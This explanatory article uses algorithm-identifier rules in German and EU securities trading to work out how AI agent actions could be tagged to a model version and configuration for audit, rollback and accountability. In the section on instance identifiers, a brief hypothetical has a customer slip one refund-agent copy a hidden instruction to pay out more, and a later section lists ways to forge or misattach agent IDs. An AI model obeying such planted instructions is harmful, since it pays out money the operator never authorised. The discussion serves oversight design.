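# Tagging every action of an AI agent to a model version and configuration: evidence from algorithm identifiers in trading

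## What a version tag records and what it is for

A version tag is a code attached to a machine's action that identifies the exact software behind it. For an AI agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, the tag would identify the model version and the configuration. The model version is a fixed set of trained weights, which developers usually offer under a dated name. The configuration is everything else that shapes the agent's behaviour. Securities trading has the longest experience with such labels, because exchanges have for years required automated orders to carry a code for the algorithm responsible. Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act has been in force since 15 May 2013, and the Frankfurt Stock Exchange has required algorithm identifiers since 1 April 2014, according to Deutsche Börse's page *High-frequency trading*. The EU's revised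 Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, MiFID II, which spread the practice to trading venues across the Union, has applied since 3 January 2018 (Europex, *The entry into application of MiFID II / MiFIR*, 2018).

### How an automated order reaches an exchange

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 200,000 shares. Offering them all at once would push the price down, so its broker uses an algorithm to split the sale into hundreds of small orders over the day. Traders call the original instruction the parent order and the small orders child orders. The algorithm sets the timing, price and size of each child order. A supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) defines an algorithm as a computerised set of instructions that on its own determines at least one parameter of an order. This definition includes a "smart" router that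 adjusts an order's size or price on the way to an exchange, but not a program that only forwards the order.

Before a child order leaves the firm, it passes through pre-trade controls, which automatically block orders outside set limits on price, value, volume or number of messages. ESMA expects firms to check the parent order and the running total as well as each child order, because an algorithm stuck in a loop could send thousands of child orders that each look harmless.

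The order then enters the exchange through a member firm. Ortkemper (2012) explained in *New rules for high-frequency trading*, an article for Germany's federal financial supervisor BaFin, that a non-member client can send orders electronically under a member's trading ID if the orders still pass through the member's controls. A diagram by FIA (2022), a trade association for the futures industry, distinguishes eight routes to a trading venue, some through a screen and some through a programming interface. The venue keeps every order in its order record, whether or not a trade results. For an executed trade, an investment firm also sends its supervisor a transaction report.

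Several firms and several programs may therefore be involved in an order that arrives under a single member's ID. According to Ortkemper, exchange surveillance staff could not tell whether an algorithm had created a given order or, if a member ran several algorithms, which one had. They needed to match the order to a single algorithm so that they could quickly exclude a wrongly programmed one from trading, without liability risks.

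BaFin supervises the German firms and the federal states supervise the exchanges, according to BaFin's *Algorithmic trading and high-frequency trading*. The Hessian Ministry of Economic Affairs supervises the Frankfurt exchange and the derivatives exchange Eurex Deutschland, and publishes its notices to traders as *Announcements by the stock exchange supervisory authority*. The state authorities may at any time demand a description of a participant's algorithmic strategies, parameters and limits, and may prohibit a strategy (BaFin, *Translation of the main provisions of the High Frequency Trading Act*, 2014). Elsewhere in the EU, national authorities supervise the firms, and ESMA tries to keep the authorities' practice consistent.

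### What an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is built on a language model, whose weights are a very large set of numbers fixed by training. The model cannot act on its own. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, describes it as stateless and stochastic, meaning that it samples a new answer at every call and keeps nothing from earlier calls except what the surrounding program gives back to it. That program runs a loop in which it shows the model the task and the available tools, carries out the step the model proposes, adds the result to the text and asks for the next step.

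Engineers have no settled name for everything around the model. Some use "scaffold" for the parts they assemble beforehand and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that the distinction blurs in practice. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Here, "configuration" means everything around the model, including settings.

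An online shop's refund agent illustrates what a version tag records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, mentions an agent with authority to make refunds at the broadcaster SiriusXM. In this example, the shop gets the model's weights from an AI developer and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any customer's message. The prompt says to refund damaged goods within thirty days and to ask for a photograph. The shop also connects tools for looking up an order, sending money back and passing the case to an employee. Permissions limit what the payment tool will accept without human approval. Memory holds notes from earlier conversations. Sampling settings such as temperature control how much chance affects the model's choice of words. The agent also depends on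 the code of its loop and the serving software that runs the model on its hardware. A change to any of these may lead the agent to grant a refund that it would have refused the day before, while the model's name stays the same.

Labelling all this is harder than labelling the trading programs that German lawmakers had in mind, partly because the parts have different owners. The shop knows when it rewrites the prompt but may never learn that the developer has altered the serving software. Memory changes with every conversation, so a tag that included its full contents would differ from one refund to the next and could not group actions. A designer therefore has to decide which parts the tag covers and which the log must capture separately. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so even a complete tag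 does not determine the action.

### Four labels on one refund

On Tuesday, the shop rewrites the agent's prompt and raises its refund limit from 100 to 250 euros. On Thursday, one of the agent's 300 running copies refunds a customer 180 euros for a coat. Four different labels could be attached to that refund, and people easily confuse them when they talk about "agent IDs".

| Label | On the coat refund | What it picks out |
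|---|---|---|
| Algorithm flag | "Automated: yes" | Every refund that any machine made |
| Algorithm identifier | "Refund agent" | Every refund by this program, before and after Tuesday |
| Version tag | "Refund agent, release 14" | Every refund under Tuesday's prompt and limit, with the same model version |
| Instance identifier | "Copy 212" | What this one running copy did |

The flag needs a definition of machine action. If an employee clicks "approve" on every refund the agent proposes, the definition must settle whether the employee or the agent made the refund. FIA places four of its eight routes outside algorithmic trading because a person at the client stands between the algorithm and the venue. ESMA is stricter and counts an order as algorithmic if an algorithm determined the price or the size, even when a trader approved it. By ESMA's test, the coat refund counts as automated if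 the agent chose the amount.

German law treated the flag and the identifier separately from the start. In BaFin's translation, the relevant clause requires exchange rules that enable participants to mark orders from algorithmic trading and to indicate the algorithms behind them. An identifier of the program still does not record Tuesday's change if the shop keeps using the code "refund agent" through every rewrite. Separate legal tests determine how much an algorithm may change before it needs a new code.

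Proposals for identifying AI agents differ on whether the identifier changes with the model. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a scheme for governing machine identities, gives each agent one persistent identifier, links it cryptographically to the model version and deployment configuration, and puts it in every audit log entry. An investigator would then have to look up which version the agent was using when it acted. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, would change the system's identifier whenever the underlying model changes, and would give a fine-tuned model a new identifier with a link to the old one. The identifier alone would then show that the model had changed, but a new prompt could go unnoticed because they treat the prompt as one of the optional details attached to an ID.

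Chan and colleagues append a second code to the system's identifier for the instance, which is roughly one chat session with its user and its history. They compare this to aviation, where "Boeing 747" names a type and the tail number names one aircraft with its own maintenance and incident history. The difference matters when something goes wrong. If a customer slips copy 212 a hidden instruction to pay out more, that copy misbehaves while the other 299, under the same version tag, work as intended. If Tuesday's prompt is at fault, all 300 share the fault and stopping copy 212 achieves very little. Reid and colleagues want identifiers specific enough to distinguish such otherwise identical copies. Otsuka and colleagues warn that a certificate for a running process proves which process is connected, but not which model or prompt it contains.

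### Audit, rollback and accountability

In an audit of the coat example, an investigator can use the version tag to look up the model, prompt, tools and limit in force. The trace, which is the recorded sequence of inputs, reasoning steps, tool calls and results in that run, shows what the agent saw and did. Running the agent again is a poor substitute for the trace because the second run may come out differently. Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which the search for a cause fails: the record has gaps, the record is complete but nobody can find the decisive step, or there is no decisive step because the harm grew out of many individually reasonable actions. They think the first two call for better record-keeping. In the third case, they argue, one can only attribute the outcome to all the participating agents together, even if each action is labeled.

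Rollback can mean restoring the previous release or correcting what the new one did. Restoring release 13 is usually easier. The shop brings back the old prompt and limit, provided that it kept them and the developer still offers the same weights. To correct release 14's mistakes, the shop has to find every refund that release wrongly paid and get the money back. Timestamps may not be enough to find them, because a shop that introduces a new version gradually will run both releases at once for a while. A tag on each payment records which release made it.

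Finding the payments does not reverse them. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) define rollback infrastructure as the means of voiding or undoing an agent's actions, and they concede that some actions, such as physical harm, cannot be undone. They also see a moral hazard, because users who can count on reversal have less reason to watch their agents. Reid and colleagues add that once an action has crossed into another organisation, the first organisation needs the other's cooperation, a contract clause or the law to reverse it. Even with a list of the payments, the shop would depend on banks and customers to reverse them.

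Accountability connects an action to the person or firm that answers for it. An AI agent is not a legal person, so someone else has to answer for what it does. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for authenticating a legal identity and tying it to the agent or its actions, without necessarily making the name public. Reid and colleagues cite two common situations in which this link breaks. Several people may share the service account an agent works through, or an agent may serve many users while nobody records whose task was whose. A version tag fixes neither problem. "Release 14" has no owner unless a register lists one, and a dispute over the coat could involve the employee who raised the limit, the shop and the developer of the model.

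Under trading law, an investment firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules, in ESMA's words, and a member that gives clients electronic access must ensure that they comply too. The algorithm identifier has therefore only ever had to show which of a firm's programs was at work, not who is responsible for an order. That is a much smaller task than people sometimes expect of tags on AI agents.

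### Where the tag sits and who assigns it

A tag can be sent with the action or stay in the operator's log. In trading, it is sent with the order. Euronext, which runs exchanges in Paris, Amsterdam and other cities, added a field to its order entry for flagging algorithms. Chan and colleagues propose the same for AI systems in their 2024 paper. An agent would include its ID in the data it sends to a service, and auditors and regulators could obtain the ID later from records. The service could then act on the tag at once. For example, a bank that notices a run of odd refunds from a shop's agent under one tag could hold them before the shop notices, and the bank would have a copy of the tag that the shop cannot edit.

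A travelling tag could also let outsiders follow one agent from service to service, and if it led straight to the system prompt, it might expose private information about users. The recipient needs some reason to believe the tag, and Chan and colleagues distinguish three frauds: altering an ID in transit, forging one in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine one to a different agent. A log avoids most of these problems and can hold far more detail, but the party whose conduct is in question keeps it. When agents of several firms deal with each other, each firm's log covers only its own side.

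The German arrangement combines the two. The order carries a short code, and the firm keeps the description. Deutsche Börse explains that the firm must supply the strategies, parameters and limits behind the code when a supervisor asks. The refund agent could work the same way, with the shop sending "release 14" to the payment provider and disclosing the prompt only when somebody entitled to see it asks.

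In Germany, trading participants assign the codes for their own algorithms. Self-description is common among AI agents too. Google's A2A protocol, a standard through which agents find and contact one another, relies on Agent Cards that operators write themselves. Otsuka and colleagues object that no third party vouches for the model behind the card, so a careless or dishonest operator can put anything on it. But self-assignment takes little effort, and the operator is often the only party that knows when a prompt has changed.

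An outside body could issue the codes or check them, as public registries do for cars and aircraft. China's filing regime for generative AI already keeps an official record of each registered service open to the public, but a register of versions would have to be much more detailed, and it is hard to imagine an office processing every rewritten prompt. An outside body may also neglect its checks. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. Another option is to compute the code from the software. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal that puts a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document, so that any modification invalidates the identity. This would prevent an operator from passing off a changed model as the old one, but the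 operator would need a new identity for the agent after every correction to the covered software, even a trivial one.

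## When a changed algorithm needs a new identifier

Firms that assign identifiers to their own algorithms need a rule for when a changed algorithm gets a new one. If every edit led to a new identifier, nobody outside the firm could keep track of them, but if the identifier never changed, a supervisor could not separate the orders sent before a faulty update from those sent afterwards. The German scheme requires a new identifier if a changed instruction makes the algorithm behave differently. The EU scheme lets a firm identify an algorithm by its code or by its trading strategy, and requires the firm to log changes separately.

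### The German rule

The High-Frequency Trading Act's clause on flags and identifiers (Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette, 2013) does not explain what counts as one algorithm and leaves such details to others. Xetra's circular *Flagging of Orders generated through algorithmic Trading* (2013) announced to members of the Frankfurt exchange that the exchange's own rules would follow.

The fullest account of the scheme is Eurex's *Algo Flagging* (2014), a presentation for members of the derivatives exchange. Eurex's rules require members to identify the algorithm whenever they enter, change or delete an order. The labels must be "comprehensible, definite and consistent". The Hessian exchange supervisor interpreted these duties in guidelines dated 20 December 2013. The guidelines were not binding, but the exchange's surveillance office used them in audits, and Eurex told members that full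 compliance would reduce their regulatory risk "towards zero".

According to the guidelines, a trading algorithm consists of all the instructions that automatically determine, change or delete at least one of seven parameters of an order:

- the instrument
- whether to buy or sell
- the size
- the order type
- the price limit
- the trading venue
- the moment at which the order goes to the venue

If a trader sets some of an order's parameters by hand, the identifier covers only the automated part. An order often passes through several programs, each of which sets a parameter or two. The identifier therefore stands for the decision path, the whole sequence of automated instructions that produced, changed or deleted the order, and not for any single program. The duty is the same whether the firm writes that sequence as one program or five. In the pension fund's sale, the algorithm that splits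 the parent order forms one decision path when it sends the child orders through a smart router and another when it sends them straight to the exchange.

A path needs a new identifier when the firm has changed any of its instructions and the path behaves differently from the previous version. Once assigned, the identifier has to stay constant. The behaviour criterion suited Eurex, which wanted its surveillance staff to be able "to describe a cause and effect relationship" between an algorithm and what happened in the market. Eurex complained that supervisors could not reproduce trading decisions when the logic and inputs behind them were no longer available.

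The weakness of this test is that the firm must judge a change's effect at release. A programmer who accidentally introduces a fault while tidying up code will keep the old identifier in good faith. The faulty orders will then carry the same identifier as the sound ones, when an investigator would most want to tell them apart.

### Same program, different identifiers

One program can contain several algorithms under the German definition. An execution program may offer one strategy that spreads an order evenly over a period, aiming for the time-weighted average price, and another that trades more when the market is busier, aiming for the volume-weighted average price. Eurex counts these as two algorithms, each with its own identifier. A member also may not use a single code for everything from a system called "my trading" if one part makes markets, continuously offering to buy and sell, and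 another does statistical arbitrage.

The identifier can change even when nobody has edited the program. Eurex gives the example of an algorithm that quotes prices for a share with a more liquid home market elsewhere. The algorithm uses futures prices while the home market is closed and the home market's prices while it is open. The instructions differ, so the member needs two identifiers, and the identifier on its quotes changes every time the home market opens or closes.

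On the other hand, an algorithm that takes in business news or the value of an index keeps its identifier if the member buys the same information from a different vendor. Eurex reasons that the algorithm itself has not changed. A set of option-pricing examples shows where the line runs. In all three, an algorithm calculates quotes for options from the price of the underlying security, which can come from several venues:

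- The algorithm receives the price without its source and always applies the same formula, known as Black 76. It needs one identifier.
- The algorithm receives the source as well, and uses it to choose between Black 76 and another model, Cox/Ross. It needs two identifiers.
- The algorithm receives the source but ignores it. It needs one identifier.

Eurex applies the same reasoning to an algorithm that buys on good news and sells on bad news. The algorithm needs one identifier if it cannot distinguish between its news sources, and two if it waits ten seconds before acting on news from some of them.

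The test is therefore whether the program treats its inputs differently, and only someone who knows the program's internals can tell. This keeps the number of identifiers down, but it doesn't cover bad input data, a common cause of trouble. If a new vendor supplies wrong prices, the algorithm may send terrible orders under the same identifier. Similarly, if the refund agent's order-lookup tool begins to return wrong delivery dates, the agent will refuse valid claims under the same prompt, model and release number, and the investigator will have to find the cause in the trace.

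The guidelines also exempt some simple algorithms from labelling. Rounding a price to the exchange's permitted steps, holding orders until the market opens and converting a market order into one with a price limit all count as algorithms, but members need not identify them when they are part of a system that only forwards orders. A broker's safety function that deletes all of a client's orders when the connection fails also needs no identifier. This exception does not cover a function that selects which orders to delete.

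The principle of the whole decision path does not always hold when an order passes from one member to another. Suppose member B's algorithm creates an order and sends it to the exchange through member A. If A forwards the order unchanged, it must also pass on B's identifier or a unique code that replaces it. But if A's own router changes any of the seven parameters, A must send its own identifier and may leave out B's. An investigator at the exchange would then see only the router's identifier and would have to ask A which algorithm created the order.

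### How many identifiers five instructions can need

Because the identifier stands for a path, the number of possible identifiers depends on how the instructions can combine. Eurex illustrated this with a member that has five instructions. An order that passes through instructions 1 to 5 in sequence could carry the code 12345, and one that passes through 5, 3, 4 and then 1 could carry 5341. The member could also store each path in a database when an order first takes it and give it the next free number, or number all the paths in advance. In Eurex's diagram of advance numbering, the paths that begin with instruction 1 and use exactly three instructions alone take up twelve numbers.

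If an order can pass through any selection of the five instructions in any sequence, but through each at most once, there are 5 paths with one instruction, 5 × 4 = 20 with two, 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 with three, 120 with four and 120 with five, which makes 325. If the sequence is fixed, so that instruction 3 can never come before instruction 2, a path is determined by which instructions it uses. Each instruction is either in or out, so there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 paths, leaving out the empty one.

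| Instructions | Paths if any order is possible | Paths if the order is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 7 |
| 5 | 325 | 31 |
| 10 | 9,864,100 | 1,023 |

A single update can also affect many identifiers. If the member rewrites instruction 3 in a way that changes behaviour wherever it runs, every path through it becomes a new algorithm. Of the 325 paths, 261 include instruction 3 and need new identifiers, while the other 64 keep theirs. If the instructions always run in a fixed order, 16 of the 31 paths need new identifiers.

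These are upper limits, since a member needs identifiers only for the paths its orders take. Assigning numbers on first use avoids thousands of codes for paths that never occur, but the exchange cannot interpret the resulting number "2" unless the member keeps the database. The code 5341 is more informative, but it shows a change to instruction 3 only if the rewritten instruction gets a new digit. Markets Media's *German Regulator Warns on Algo Tagging* reports that a Hessian official conceded within months that the supervisor had underestimated the difficulties.

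Identifying each path separately would take far more identifiers for AI agents, because an agent chooses each step as it runs and can use the same tool repeatedly. With five tools and up to ten steps, there are 12,207,030 possible sequences, and most would never occur twice, so this would amount to giving each run its own identifier. For agents, it makes more sense to record the path in the trace and use the tag to identify the model version and configuration that chose it.

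### One algorithm named for the decision, one for the execution

The EU rules began from the transaction report. In its draft of the reporting standards, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), the Commission reasoned that algorithms which make investment decisions "may be responsible for market abuse", just as people may, and that supervisors therefore need to know which one was at work. The adopted version, Delegated Regulation 2017/590, sets three conditions for the code, which it calls a designation. The UK kept the text after leaving the EU, and Article 8(3) appears in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, a page in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The designation must be:

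- unique for each "set of code or trading strategy" that makes up the algorithm, whatever instruments or markets the algorithm trades
- used consistently for the algorithm "or version of the algorithm" once the firm has assigned it
- unique over time

The wording doesn't require version numbers. If the algorithm is a set of code, then any edit arguably produces a new set that needs a new designation. If it is a trading strategy, the firm can rewrite the program many times and keep the designation as long as the strategy stays the same. The second condition allows a designation to refer to a version but doesn't oblige the firm to give every version its own. Because designations must be unique over time, the firm cannot reuse an old one for a different algorithm, which would make old reports misleading. However, this rule doesn't define when an algorithm has become a different one, so two firms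 could make the same edit and reasonably disagree about whether it requires a new designation.

The EU scheme also differs from the German one by identifying single algorithms rather than a path. It has separate fields for the investment decision (what to buy or sell) and the execution (how and where to carry it out). In the pension fund's sale, the fund itself decided to sell, so the broker names no one for the investment decision and names its splitting algorithm for the execution. If the fund had given a manager discretion over its portfolio and the manager's algorithm had picked the shares, the manager would report that algorithm as the investment decision-maker. When several people or algorithms contribute to the execution, the firm must name the one primarily responsible, using criteria it set beforehand.

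Trading venues keep the same two fields in their order records, which also cover orders that never led to a trade. Article 2 of Delegated Regulation 2017/580, *Identification of the relevant parties*, requires them to record both fields alongside the member and the client. In the rules that FCA (2026) adopted for the UK, the table of fields allows a designation of up to 50 characters. Because order messages have to be short, venues commonly accept a short numerical code in the message and match it to the full designation using a list that the member supplies separately. If the member lists the wrong designation for a code, the venue's records attribute every order with that code to the wrong algorithm.

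Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026) reports that the UK's revised regime takes effect on 3 April 2028. The regime keeps the fields for the decision-maker but adds a code, NPEX, that a venue can use to indicate that a person made the decision without identifying that person, and it has no equivalent anonymous code for algorithms.

German exchanges still have their own identifiers. The Frankfurt exchange (Frankfurter Wertpapierbörse, 2026) retains a section on marking orders and algorithms in its rules, the *Börsenordnung*. It also requires members to certify that they have thoroughly tested an algorithm or strategy before introducing or comprehensively updating it. At the smaller Tradegate Berlin Stock Exchange, *Test und Registrierung von Handelsalgorithmen zur Verwendung im elektronischen Handelssystem TRADEGATE* (2026) requires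 a permanently assigned code for each algorithm. Members register the algorithm by emailing a table with their own number, the algorithm's code of up to 20 characters and a "y" or "n" for whether they have tested it. The notice links the test to the algorithm's first use and does not cover later versions. EU law also requires venues to make algorithms identifiable. Under the Austrian version, available in the legal database JUSLINE, exchanges use members' flags to tell algorithms apart.

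### The firm's own change log

The firm must internally record the version details that the designation leaves out. Under Article 5(7) of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017), an investment firm must keep records of every material change to its trading software. The records must show who made each change, when they made it, who approved it and what kind of change it was. Article 11 also requires a person designated by senior management to review each material change beforehand, with more scrutiny for larger changes. The firm must also tell the traders in charge of the algorithm, the compliance staff and the risk managers about any change in how its systems work.

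Orders do not include any part of the log, so firms do not have to tell the exchange about every edit. A supervisor who wants the version history, however, has to ask the firm for it.

A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, an emergency measure known as kill functionality. For that purpose, Article 12(3) requires it to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order it has sent. For example, if a firm has 4,000 open orders and one of its algorithms malfunctions, it can withdraw that algorithm's 600 orders and leave the other 3,400 in place.

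An identifier for the algorithm is enough for withdrawing orders in an emergency, because the firm can accept withdrawing the old version's orders along with the new version's. But to find and correct the trades that a faulty version made, the firm needs to know which version was running.

### Recovering the version from the identifier and the log

A supervisor can combine the two records to find which version of an algorithm sent an order. Suppose an execution algorithm has the designation EX-07, the log lists changes on 3 March and 17 March, and the order is dated 10 March. If both changes went live on their logged dates, the 3 March version sent the order, and the log shows who wrote and approved it. This method requires nothing from the exchange and no new identifier for each release.

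Using the log and the time of an order to identify the version fails if two versions run under one designation at the same time, as in the refund shop's gradual release. Trading firms are likely to release changes gradually too, because the European Commission regulation calls for controlled deployment, with cautious limits on the number of instruments and markets. On 10 March, EX-07 might have been running in its new form on one exchange and in its old form on the rest. Unless the log also records where each version was running, the time of an order is not enough to identify the version that sent it, whereas a separate identifier for each release would be.

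The log can also leave out important information. Article 5(7) covers only material changes, so a change that the firm wrongly considered immaterial may have no entry. The article requires the firm to record "the nature of the change", which the firm could do by writing "adjusted slicing logic". It does not require the firm to keep a runnable copy of the old program. "When a change was made" may also not mean when the change reached the market. A programmer might finish the work on Monday and the firm might release it on Thursday, so a careful log needs both times.

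The report also identifies only the algorithm primarily responsible. If the fault was in a router that altered the order after EX-07 created it, the supervisor can reconstruct EX-07's version perfectly and still examine the wrong program. The German path identifier would have included the router, at least within one firm. Updates to software from outside suppliers can also go unrecorded. Article 4 requires a firm to have the necessary documentation for software it has bought, but the firm can log a supplier's update only if it knows about the update.

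The refund agent's identifier and log would work well when the shop makes a change itself and releases it to all 300 copies at once. They would work badly during a gradual release, and not at all if the AI developer changed something without notice.

### Material changes, retraining and gradual drift

The 2017 regulation never defined what counts as a material change. ESMA's February 2026 briefing on algorithmic trading, which does not bind firms or national authorities, counts a change as material if it "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of the software or strategy. The word "may" makes this test wider than the German one and easier to apply, because a firm only has to recognise that behaviour could change, rather than correctly predict that it will. The programmer tidying up code would often have to conclude that the edit could have such an effect.

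ESMA gives examples of changes after which a firm should consider retesting an algorithm. They include new rules for determining price, timing or quantity, and changes to how the algorithm splits or routes orders. Other examples are new markets or instruments, altered thresholds or kill switches, replaced data feeds or suppliers, and retrained machine-learning components. Firms have to timestamp, approve and record all material changes. Many of these changes can be important enough to test and log without leading to a new identifier under the older rules.

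| Event | German identifier | EU designation | On ESMA's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home market opens and the quoting algorithm switches price source | New | Unclear: one program, arguably one strategy | No, nobody modified anything |
| Firm replaces its news vendor | Same | Same | Yes |
| Firm uses the algorithm in another market | Same if the instructions stay the same | Same | Yes |
| Firm rewrites the code with no effect on behaviour | Same | New if identified by code, same if by strategy | No |
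| Firm retrains a machine-learning component | Unclear: are trained numbers instructions? | Unclear | Yes |

The briefing also distinguishes an algorithm, which may be tied to particular instruments, venues or strategies, from a strategy. A strategy is decision logic that pursues a defined objective, such as market making or arbitrage, through one or more algorithms, and it must produce trading behaviour that an observer can distinguish. ESMA wrote this definition partly because firms had lumped strategies together or split them into thousands. The definition helps in deciding what to test, but an identifier may refer to either code or a strategy, so a supervisor still has to find out which one a given firm's identifiers represent.

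The older tests fit retraining worst. People change a conventional program's behaviour by changing its instructions. Retraining a machine-learning system replaces the numbers inside the model and can leave the instructions that run it identical. A firm could argue that the German test does not apply because no instruction has changed, much as in the data vendor case. The argument would be poor, since those numbers determine what the algorithm does, but the 2013 wording does not rule it out. ESMA's list explicitly includes retraining, which removes the doubt for testing and logging.

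Small recalibrations are harder to deal with. ESMA warns that a series of them can add up to a material change in an algorithm's output that the firm never tests. If a model adjusted itself every night and each adjustment moved its prices by a hundredth of a percent in the same direction, no single change would attract attention, but after 100 trading days the prices would be off by about one percent. ESMA expects firms to manage this risk but gives no threshold at which the accumulated change becomes material. A firm could set its own threshold, run the algorithm on the same historical market data every week, and compare the result with that of the last tested version rather than the previous week's. Once the difference passed the threshold, the firm would test the algorithm again and issue a new identifier. An AI agent that adds notes to its memory after every conversation drifts in a similar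 way. A shop that uses one to handle refunds could run it regularly on a fixed set of old requests and compare its decisions with those of the last tested version.

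## What compliance cost firms and exchanges

Most of the evidence on the cost of algorithm identifiers comes from people who had an interest in making it look high or low. Trading firms and their advisers had reason to make the German rules of 2014 sound expensive because the EU was still working out its own, while exchange managers wanted firms to keep trading and so had reason to play down the difficulty. British regulators have since published estimates in pounds, but these cover all transaction reporting, in which only two of the 65 fields concern the algorithm. The practitioners' accounts are therefore most useful for identifying which tasks took work, and the official figures for setting an upper limit on the cost.

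### The German introduction

Before a firm could label its orders, it had to decide how many algorithms it had. In *Identity crisis for algos*, posted on Finextra the day after Xetra and Eurex published their rule changes in 2013, an outside contributor predicted that firms would have to draw up a taxonomy. One firm might count its trading system as a single algorithm with many parameter settings, while another might count the same system as many algorithms running side by side. The contributor also asked whether a program needed a second identifier when it ran on a fast server beside the exchange's own machines, because it might behave differently in the market there. Under the test the Hessian supervisor adopted, faster hardware alone would not require a second identifier, because the instructions stay the same. Staff at each firm still had to go through its programs and apply the test.

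Agreeing on the test also took a lot of work. Vassiliki Veliou, a vice president at Eurex, told a London conference in 2014 that even after the seven order parameters were settled, more talks were needed on how to capture the whole decision path. According to Markets Media, she called the discussions "very burdensome" and expected such rules to be very hard to harmonise across Europe. Her account deserves some weight because Eurex supported the identifiers and had little reason to make them sound troublesome.

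The work continued after the first list. Shortly before the duty began, Parsons wrote in *Algo flagging looms large in Germany*, an article for the derivatives publication FOW, that firms would continually have to decide whether a change amounted to new trading behaviour. One practitioner told Parsons that even seemingly minor changes to an algorithm's parameters could dramatically alter how it placed orders. A firm that adjusts its parameters every day would therefore have to make this decision every day. Rob Boardman, chief executive of the broker ITG, said that firms had already diverted resources to the task, but did not say how much.

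When an order passed through several firms, it was also unclear how much each should disclose. Christian Voigt of Fidessa, a supplier of trading software, gave the conference the example of a client who instructs a broker to run an algorithm on the client's behalf. He wanted the EU to settle what makes an algorithm unique, how finely firms should divide their algorithms, and how much each regulated firm in the chain should report. The EU later avoided much of the difficulty by asking each firm only about algorithms within that firm.

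Identifiers could also clash. Sam Tyfield, a partner at the law firm Vedder Price, told Parsons that when one member sends orders through another's gateway, neither controls the other's numbering. Suppose a small member gives its market-making algorithm the number 17, and the larger member that forwards its orders already uses 17 for a router. The exchange would then receive orders from two different algorithms under the same number. The Hessian guidelines allowed the forwarding member to substitute another unique code, but it would then have to keep a table translating its clients' numbers.

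Tyfield also believed that many firms did not know the rule covered them. Every direct member of a German exchange that used a trading algorithm had to identify it, but the law's name suggested that the law concerned high-frequency traders, and firms that did not meet that definition assumed they were exempt.

The exchanges and their supervisors also had costs. Eurex added a field to its trading system and issued guidance, and the trade surveillance unit bought new technology to analyse the data. None of the 2014 accounts gives a figure for these costs. FIA's *Regulating automated trading* (2014), an article by Miroslav Budimir of Deutsche Börse and Randolf Roth of Eurex, concludes that authorities should give venues and members time to modify their systems. Germany had allowed almost eleven months between the law's entry into force and the first compulsory identifiers.

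### Which fears came true

Veliou's account and the Hessian supervisor's admission confirm that defining an algorithm was difficult. The fear about unaware firms looks exaggerated, at least when measured by orders. Karsten Hiestermann of the Hessian supervisory authority told the same conference that members had flagged between 90% and 95% of orders. Many small firms could still have done nothing, because a few large members can account for most of an exchange's orders. It is also unclear whether Hiestermann meant all orders or only automated ones.

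The prediction that identifiers would hamper trading came mainly from one source. PJ Di Giammarino, who founded the regulatory think tank JWG, told Parsons that firms might concentrate on tagging their decision processes when they should be adapting their algorithms to the market. FinTech Futures' *Algo tagging*, a JWG opinion piece from the month the duty began, makes the same argument in almost the same words, so it is not independent support. JWG argued by analogy with motor racing that it is reasonable to ask who was driving when a car crashes, but that requiring drivers to explain their decisions during the race could distract them and make it more dangerous.

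The comparison overstates what an order had to contain. Eurex's new field held a four-byte number, and the member explained the algorithm behind it only on request. Four bytes can represent about 4.3 billion values, more than 400 times the number of possible paths through ten freely ordered instructions. Looking up a number that the firm assigned in advance adds very little work to each order, though assembling one from the steps the order has just taken adds more. The 2014 accounts contain no measurements of order speed before and after 1 April, so they don't show how much the field affected speed, but its design gives little reason to expect a large effect.

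They also contain no figures showing that trading left Germany. Voigt had told Parsons that firms might send orders to other countries, because the requirement applied only to exchanges regulated in Germany. Budimir and Roth wrote in January 2014 that the long-term effect of the new measures on liquidity was still uncertain.

Even a fall in volume would have been hard to attribute to the identifiers, because other rules took effect at around the same time. On 1 December 2013, German exchanges began limiting the ratio of members' orders to their trades and charging fees for excessive use of their systems. Foreign high-frequency firms without a suitable licence had until 14 February 2014 to apply for one. The identifiers followed on 1 April. A trader who left that spring could have left for any of these reasons. Of these, Budimir and Roth singled out the need for some non-EU firms to open an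 office in the EU. In 2018, the EU-wide rules removed much of the incentive to avoid the identifiers by moving to an exchange in another EU country.

### Routine work since 2018

The EU rules have made it a regular clerical task for members to correct and extend the lists that match short codes to algorithms. Equiduct (2023), a venue for trading European shares, sets out what this involves in its specification for members' software developers.

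Suppose a member of Equiduct starts using the execution algorithm EX-07 there on a Monday. Equiduct accepts only capital letters and digits, so the member has to call the algorithm EX07. The member chooses a short code, say 20417, and includes it in the orders. It must upload a file linking 20417 to EX07 by 4 a.m. Central European Time on Tuesday, but does not have to register the code beforehand. Each line of the file gives the short code, the full identifier, the date the link takes effect, and whether the identifier belongs to an algorithm, a person or a company.

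Equiduct processes the file at 4 a.m. and returns a copy showing whether each line passed. A line fails if, for example, the member previously assigned the code 20417 to a different algorithm and the dates overlap. The member is expected to investigate every problem urgently. If the member uses a code but forgets to send a line for it, the code remains outstanding until the member sends the line.

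Equiduct limits corrections. A member can change the identifier behind a code for future days and for the previous trading day, but can change older entries only if they were missing, provisional or otherwise invalid. Without this limit, a member could attribute last month's orders to a different algorithm after learning that a supervisor was interested in them.

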